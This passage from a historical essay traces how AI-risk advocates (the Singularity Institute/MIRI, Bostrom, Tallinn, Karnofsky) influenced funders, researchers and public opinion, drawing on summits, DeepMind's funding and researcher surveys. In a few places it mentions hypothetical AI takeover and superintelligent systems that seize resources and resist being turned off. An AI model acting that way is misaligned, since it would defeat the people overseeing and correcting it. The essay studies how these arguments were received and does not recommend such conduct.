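Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the effects of warnings about AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described harms it was already causing, or described its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias. This counts against Nordmann's complaint that speculation draws attention away from real problems, at least over the short duration of an experiment.

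In an experiment with about 2,400 American adults, reported in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that transformative AI was expected by 2026, others by 2030, and others by 2060. The forecasts had only a modest effect on when people expected AI to take jobs, and hardly changed their support for policies such as retraining. If a single forecast has so little effect, an advocate who exaggerates how soon AI will arrive risks being publicly wrong for very little gain.

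But a few sentences in a survey are much weaker than a vivid story such as *AI 2027*, or a prediction that people hear repeatedly from someone they admire. Neither pair of researchers questioned its subjects again after a forecast failed, so they could not measure the loss of trust that the advocates' critics feared.

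## How researchers, funders and the public came to judge alignment concerns

In 2007 Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped found Skype and sold his shares, came across Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity* and its prediction that human civilisation would end in less than thirty years. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* reports that he wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's writings, more than a thousand articles and blog posts, and spent most of a year reading them in order on his phone. Afterwards he arranged a meeting with Yudkowsky, which lasted four hours, and wrote the Singularity Institute a cheque for $5,000.

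Tallinn later became one of the main funders of work on AI risk. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists his support at $1.6 million. He also put nearly $200,000 into founding Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, and in 2014 he helped found the Future of Life Institute, which works on dangers from technology.

An overconfident essay led Tallinn to become an important donor, even though Yudkowsky had conceded in 1998 that its central calculation was "not a technical argument". But Tallinn spent a year reading before he gave any money. The alarming opening got his attention, and the arguments that followed seem to have persuaded him.

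Tallinn found the essay three years before the AI company DeepMind was founded, which conflicts with a report in Fortune (2020) that investing in DeepMind first made him worry. If that report were right, the early writing would have mattered less. Tallinn also told Karnofsky in 2011 that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention (GiveWell, 2011). He considered this its most important contribution by far, since the AI developers he spoke to were not necessarily aware of the issue.

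Tallinn learned to present the subject more gently than Yudkowsky had. The Cambridge centre also studies climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons, and he told Popular Science that these topics were "gateway drugs" that might draw people in until they took AI seriously. This approach also gives up some candour to persuade people, though it relies on respectable subjects rather than frightening claims.

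### The summits and DeepMind's first investor

The institute's main recruiting event was the Singularity Summit, which it founded in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* reports that the event regularly drew more than 800 people and had around 25 speakers, including the philosopher David Chalmers and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. At the 2010 meeting, according to Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010*, the institute's president, Michael Vassar, said that people and everyone they loved would either be "killed by robots" or live forever.

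The Singularity Institute judged that its outreach had worked. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The institute now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers among them, if it could afford to pay them.

The 2010 summit also helped to launch DeepMind, the company that did most to make AGI a serious industrial goal. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, gave a talk there on how to build an AGI. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that the lecture was an "alibi" for getting a minute with Thiel, who funded the conference.

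According to *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, on Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind, Shane Legg introduced his co-founder Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he opened with a prepared remark about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, according to Business Insider. Thiel invited the founders to a meeting the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, roughly 70% of the £2 million they raised.

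Thiel put $2.25 million into DeepMind, more than the $1.6 million his foundation gave over the years to the Singularity Institute, which warned about AGI. Hodson reports that early investors made a 5,000% return when Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in 2014. At that rate, Thiel would have made a profit of about $112 million, roughly 70 times what his foundation gave the institute.

One objection to the advocates is that they sped up the technology they feared. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the goal seriously, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, but his claim about DeepMind agrees with the other accounts.

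It is harder to say how much difference the introduction made. Hassabis had been planning a career in AI since he was about twenty and might have found the money elsewhere, but AGI was so unfashionable in 2010 that few investors would have considered it. A LessWrong review of Mallaby's book says that Thiel was comfortable investing partly because the idea was contrarian, and that he stopped by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and mainstream. The advocates' influence also had limits, since the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012 came from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, not from anyone at the summits.

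Some people who share Yudkowsky's worries think that, if AGI was coming anyway, it was still better for it to be built by companies whose founders had heard the warnings than by a hedge fund or an advertising business whose founders had not. This defence was more persuasive before Google bought DeepMind and the companies began racing each other.

The message also attracted people, such as Thiel, who drew the opposite lesson from it. He told the 2009 summit that his greatest fear was that the singularity would take too long, not that robots would rise up. In September 2025, according to Gizmodo, he told a private audience that the modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

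### Why AI researchers dismissed the concern

While the summits were attracting donors, most AI researchers were unimpressed. In 2009 the field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a panel to consider the fear that people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel was "skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors" (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2021, *AI Risk Skepticism*) and doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, a singularity or a large-scale loss of control.

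The panel identified the worry by the kind of people who held it, which suggests that their reputation did some harm. But the society would have had less reason to convene a panel if futurists had kept quiet.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the risk is severe, collected critics' insults, such as "crypto-religious", "hype", "alchemists" and "Terminator-like fantasies". Many of the most colourful came from outside AI research, including "nerd Apocalypse", which the web developer Maciej Cegłowski used. Supporters knew they had an image problem. One asked that a history of the field call Vinge a professor of computer science as well as a novelist, because people so often dismissed the subject as science fiction.

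Yampolskiy also classifies the arguments behind the insults. He lists 35, including that superintelligence is impossible, that it is too far away to worry about, and that someone could always turn the machine off. None of them is that earlier predictions had failed. The closest is a complaint that safety researchers don't write code, which is about their qualifications rather than their record of predictions.

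His survey is not neutral. He compares the sceptics to people who deny climate change and accuses them of rejecting a "scientific consensus", but that consensus is largely among the AI safety community, which people join because they are worried about AI. He does give one revealing example of motive. After he and a colleague published a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted them, worried about how such work might affect AI funding.

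Researchers gave similar reasons in interviews. In 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, held long interviews with 97 AI researchers, most of them chosen because they had papers at major conferences. They disagreed about whether the alignment problem was real. Those who rejected it commonly said that engineers would solve it during normal development, that people are not perfectly aligned with one another either, or that companies would test their systems before using them. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who led AI research at Baidu, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was arguing that the problem was remote, not that the people warning about it had been wrong before.

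People don't always know or admit why they dislike an idea. A researcher who had found the Singularity Summits embarrassing might still give an interviewer a technical objection. Karnofsky heard from friends in the field that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, and that some were reluctant to discuss it "for fear of appearing unserious to others". Researchers with that fear could avoid the subject simply because they expected their colleagues to laugh, even if they had no argument against the risk.

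Some critics cite the early advocates explicitly. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on the "TESCREAL bundle", their acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, Extropianism and singularitarianism. They argue that both the race to build AGI and the fear of it grew out of this bundle, and that it inherited much from twentieth-century eugenics. They plainly count this legacy against alignment concerns, but they object to the advocates' values and ancestry, so more careful forecasts in the 1990s would not have satisfied them.

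### The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mainly for commercial reasons rather than because "singularity" had become an embarrassment. MIRI (2013) explained that it had sold the summits to Singularity University a month earlier and agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two.

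MIRI kept the same mission when it changed its name. It chose the new name after doing market research, in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". So it copied university departments, which tend to have very general names. In the announcement, MIRI predicted that some people would worry that the name did not explain what the institute did, and called this "a feature, not a bug".

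Besides changing its name, the institute put less effort into publicity from 2013 and more into the mathematics of safe AI. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Muehlhauser with making it more professional and improving its reputation with donors and AI researchers. These changes imply that its leaders thought the old image was hurting it, though they also had other reasons to reorganise. Nobody can tell how many researchers changed their minds because of the new name.

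The word "singularity" has since become respectable again. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told a Stanford audience in 2026 that people would look back and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). The head of a successful laboratory can say this without losing credibility, but a small charity with no products could not.

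### *Superintelligence* and the 2015 letter

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* with Oxford University Press in 2014. In it he argued, much as the institute had, that a machine far more intelligent than people could pursue almost any goal, that most goals would give it reasons to gain resources and resist interference, and that its makers might get only one chance to choose the goal. In the book's best-known example, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible uses the atoms in human bodies to make more paper clips.

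In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that many of the book's points were "probably wrong", and that he had chosen each "might" and "probably" deliberately. He mostly avoided the word "singularity" because of its techno-utopian associations. He relied on surveys of experts rather than giving his own date for superintelligence, and pointed out that since the 1940s people had been predicting that human-level AI was about twenty years away.

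*Superintelligence* is cautious about its evidence, but one chapter still argues that the default outcome may well be doom. The book nevertheless reached people the institute had not. Elon Musk recommended it to his followers in August 2014 and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

The following January, the Future of Life Institute brought together AI researchers and people worried about the risk in Puerto Rico. An open letter came out of the meeting, and thousands of people eventually signed it, including Hassabis, Musk, Stephen Hawking and many leading AI researchers. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and said that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". It didn't mention extinction or give any dates.

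A researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could sign this letter, so the signatures are weak evidence that researchers accepted Bostrom's argument. But the letter made the subject safer to discuss. Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, about eighteen times the Singularity Institute's budget for 2009.

Bostrom had been on the Extropians' mailing list, and Tallinn had helped to found the organisation that held the meeting. Their respectable campaign avoided the language of the earlier, disreputable one, but it drew its people and some of its money from the same network.

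### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky, an influential figure, left the best record of how the legacy affected one such person. In September 2016 he published his reasons for changing his mind, both in a short post, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

When he first heard the institute's ideas in 2007, he found them fascinating and accepted their basic logic, that nothing guaranteed a powerful AI would share human values. He thought the issue deserved more attention than it was getting. But he did not feel qualified to judge the arguments, so he looked at who believed them. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise did, and many people he spoke to called the ideas "wacky" or "silly". He assumed that experts had good objections and were not bothering to state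 them.

The institute's own confidence made this worse. Karnofsky, who would later control the largest budget in the field, thought its staff had unrealistic ideas of their abilities. One reason, which he had left out of his 2012 criticism, was that they seemed to think it seriously possible that they would build AGI themselves, well ahead of anyone else. The plans Yudkowsky had written in 2000 were still damaging the institute's credibility with him.

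His view began to change in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were not interested in the institute's questions, but did not say that those colleagues had strong arguments against them. In June 2014 he wrote that his best guess was that people were neglecting a problem they could usefully work on.

The response to *Superintelligence* surprised Karnofsky more than anything else. He had skimmed the book before publication and found its message very similar to the institute's, though "more clearly and carefully stated", and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. Nobody used his own argument that AI could remain a mere tool,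 which he had thought might explain the experts' silence. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference then convinced him that the experts did not have the hidden objections he had suspected.

Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* made the subject a major priority for Open Philanthropy. By April 2026 the foundation had given MIRI $15.9 million, nearly ten times what either Thiel's foundation or Tallinn had given.

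Bostrom's argument was roughly the same as earlier ones, but careful wording, academic status and good timing could each explain its better reception. He was an Oxford professor published by a university press, and his book came out a few months after Google paid $600 million for DeepMind. The better reception is therefore not clear evidence that presentation made the difference.

According to Karnofsky, his friends also said that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, which counts against the idea that the early advocates had driven researchers away. Researchers who had never encountered the argument could not have rejected it because of how Yudkowsky made it. The institute may have failed to reach them mainly because it wrote for its own website and supporters, and few people in AI read its work.

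Advances in AI also affected Karnofsky directly. In deep learning, engineers train large neural networks on data. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The rise of these methods made him doubt that people would be able to see how an AI reached its decisions, and suggested to him that an agent might be easier to build than a tool. So even he could not have credited his change of mind entirely to better advocacy.

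### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement is as alarming as anything the early advocates wrote, and simpler than most of it. It gives no date, probability or account of how the disaster would happen. It therefore avoids much of Schneider's problem, because it is short enough for a headline without exaggeration. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 90%.

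That is also its weakness, because the signatories agreed on a priority but might have disagreed completely about what to do. A 2% risk and a 90% risk call for very different policies. The sentence also makes no predictions, so it gives the public no track record to help them decide whether to trust the signatories.

Some of the signatories had long connections with the early advocates. Two of them, Hassabis and Legg, had gone to the 2010 summit to find Thiel. Hinton, another signatory, came to the subject differently. When he left Google that spring, five months after ChatGPT came out, he told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was thirty to fifty years away or more, but no longer did. The performance of the latest AI systems had changed his mind.

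### What surveys of researchers found

Surveys allow a rough comparison over a longer period. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked four groups, including people at an AGI conference and some of the most cited AI researchers, how human-level AI would turn out for humanity. AI Impacts asked a similar question of researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

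| Survey | Participants | Chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 18% on average; 8% among the most cited |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 5% (median) |

The first row is an average, which a few very worried people can raise, so the drop to 5% doesn't show that researchers became calmer. The other three rows are easier to compare, and they are identical. The typical researcher's estimate did not change between 2016 and 2023, even as AI went from beating a champion at the board game Go to writing essays and computer programs.

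About half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 thought society should give more priority to AI safety research, and about 70% did in 2022 and 2023. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. Researchers seem to have become more interested in the problem because they expected human-level AI sooner, rather than because they found the arguments for disaster more convincing.

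The exact percentages are not very reliable. In 2022, AI Impacts asked one group for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is included in the first, so it cannot be more likely. Many people were probably giving round numbers to a question they had not thought much about. Still, if most of the field had thought the idea absurd, neither median would have been as high as 5%.

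In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in February 2025, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gain power and avoid being turned off. Bostrom had made that argument central to his book eleven years earlier. The experts who were least worried also tended to know the least about the main ideas of AI safety. This may be because the arguments worried those who read them, or because people who were already worried were more likely to read them. Still, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

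A month later the AAAI, whose panel had dismissed the futurists in 2009, published another report on the future of the field. Of 475 people who answered its survey, most of them academics, 76% thought that simply scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But 77% preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. The society now treated AGI and its dangers as ordinary subjects for a report. Both surveys predate the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, so researchers' opinions may have changed a good deal since.

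### Crying wolf

As concern about AI became more common, more people accused those giving the warnings of raising false alarms. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world had not ended. At the same event, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once thought trains and electricity would end the world too.

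Guo's comparison with early fears of trains and electricity is wrong. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers had good reason to fear badly insulated electric cables, but there is little sign that serious experts expected either technology to kill everyone. Another common comparison is with the millennium bug, a fault that people feared would make computers fail in 2000 because they stored only the last two digits of the year. The disaster did not happen, partly because programmers had spent years and billions of dollars fixing the fault, and a warning that people act on in this way can look like a false alarm afterwards.

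Roose's charge was harder to answer. One writer who shared the concern about AI responded by asking people on Twitter for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had already proved false. Nobody produced one. Critics instead pointed to OpenAI's delay in releasing a weak language model in 2019, mainly over fears of misinformation, and to proposals for strict rules on AI systems that turned out to be harmless. A call for precautions isn't a prediction of disaster, but the writer conceded that some of the proposed limits had been far too low. The search was not thorough, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were already sympathetic.

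In 2025, critics looking for failed predictions of disaster did not mention the best candidate. In November 1996, Yudkowsky wrote that human history would end in less than thirty years, a period that ran out in November 2026. Even this example doesn't quite fit, because he was looking forward to the singularity at the time. His firmest failed prediction of disaster was about nanotechnology, and the critics did not mention that either. They were arguing about language models and regulation, and most had probably never heard of the Extropians.

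Some critics object to a specific forecast. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because no company had used self-improving AI to leave its rivals far behind. *AI 2027*, the best-known story of that kind, had been published four months earlier and placed this lead two years after its publication. By November 2026 METR had found that AI was substantially speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes Sacks's verdict look premature.

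On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. A hoax is a deliberate deception, but the early advocates' careers suggest that they meant what they said, even if they were mistaken. By early November, according to Reuters, Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

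Our World in Data reported in November 2026 that 73% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll that September were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had asked 2,000 American adults about AI that could do most jobs better than people. In that survey, 34% expected such AI to be harmful, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad and possibly cause human extinction. The two surveys allow a rough comparison, but their questions are too different to measure the change in opinion. People can also be concerned about a threat they consider unlikely, as when they insure their houses against fire.

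Paul Christiano added a new deadline to the dispute over whether AI warnings were crying wolf. He had helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback and had for years been more moderate than Yudkowsky. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, without saying by when. In November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

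If there has been no takeover by the end of 2029, many people will say Christiano was wrong. But "high" might mean 20% or 70%, so a stated probability would have given fair-minded listeners a clearer claim to judge.

### Why AI progress hides the effect of the legacy

Nearly every improvement in alignment's reputation came soon after an advance in AI, which makes the early advocates harder to judge than if opinion had changed while the technology stayed the same.

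| Period | What happened to the concern | What happened in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | The institute turns to research and changes its name | A neural network transforms image recognition |
| 2014–2016 | *Superintelligence*, the open letter, Open Philanthropy's money | Google buys DeepMind, whose program then beats a Go champion |
| 2022–2023 | The statement on extinction | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
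| 2026 | Most Americans say they are concerned about human survival | AI solves famous mathematical problems |

The table is consistent with three views of the advocates' influence. They may have been essential because they had the arguments ready when people finally wanted them. They may have done harm by making a bad impression, which the machines' impressive abilities eventually outweighed. Or they may have made no difference, and Hinton and others would have reached the same worries on their own once machines could hold a conversation.

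Statisticians can hardly make their usual comparison here, between places where AI was equally advanced but people had read different amounts of the early writing, because ChatGPT reached most of the world within months and news of the warnings spread with it. Field's survey comes closest because it measures what individual experts know, but it can't show whether they learned about the risk before or after they began to worry.

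Even a comparison that held AI progress constant would give a misleading picture of the advocates' effect on public concern, because they influenced that progress. They introduced Hassabis to Thiel, DeepMind's success helped prompt the founding of OpenAI, and OpenAI released the chatbot that alarmed Hinton. If part of the public's concern arose this way, removing the effect of AI progress would also remove part of the advocates' effect. Crediting them for that part would be odd, however, because they would have drawn attention to the danger by helping to bring it closer.

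Most of the people whom the early advocates put off left no record of it. Tallinn gave interviews about the essay that won him over, and Karnofsky published a long explanation of why he had changed his mind. A graduate student who read the same essay in 2007, dismissed it and worked on something else would have had no reason to write about it.
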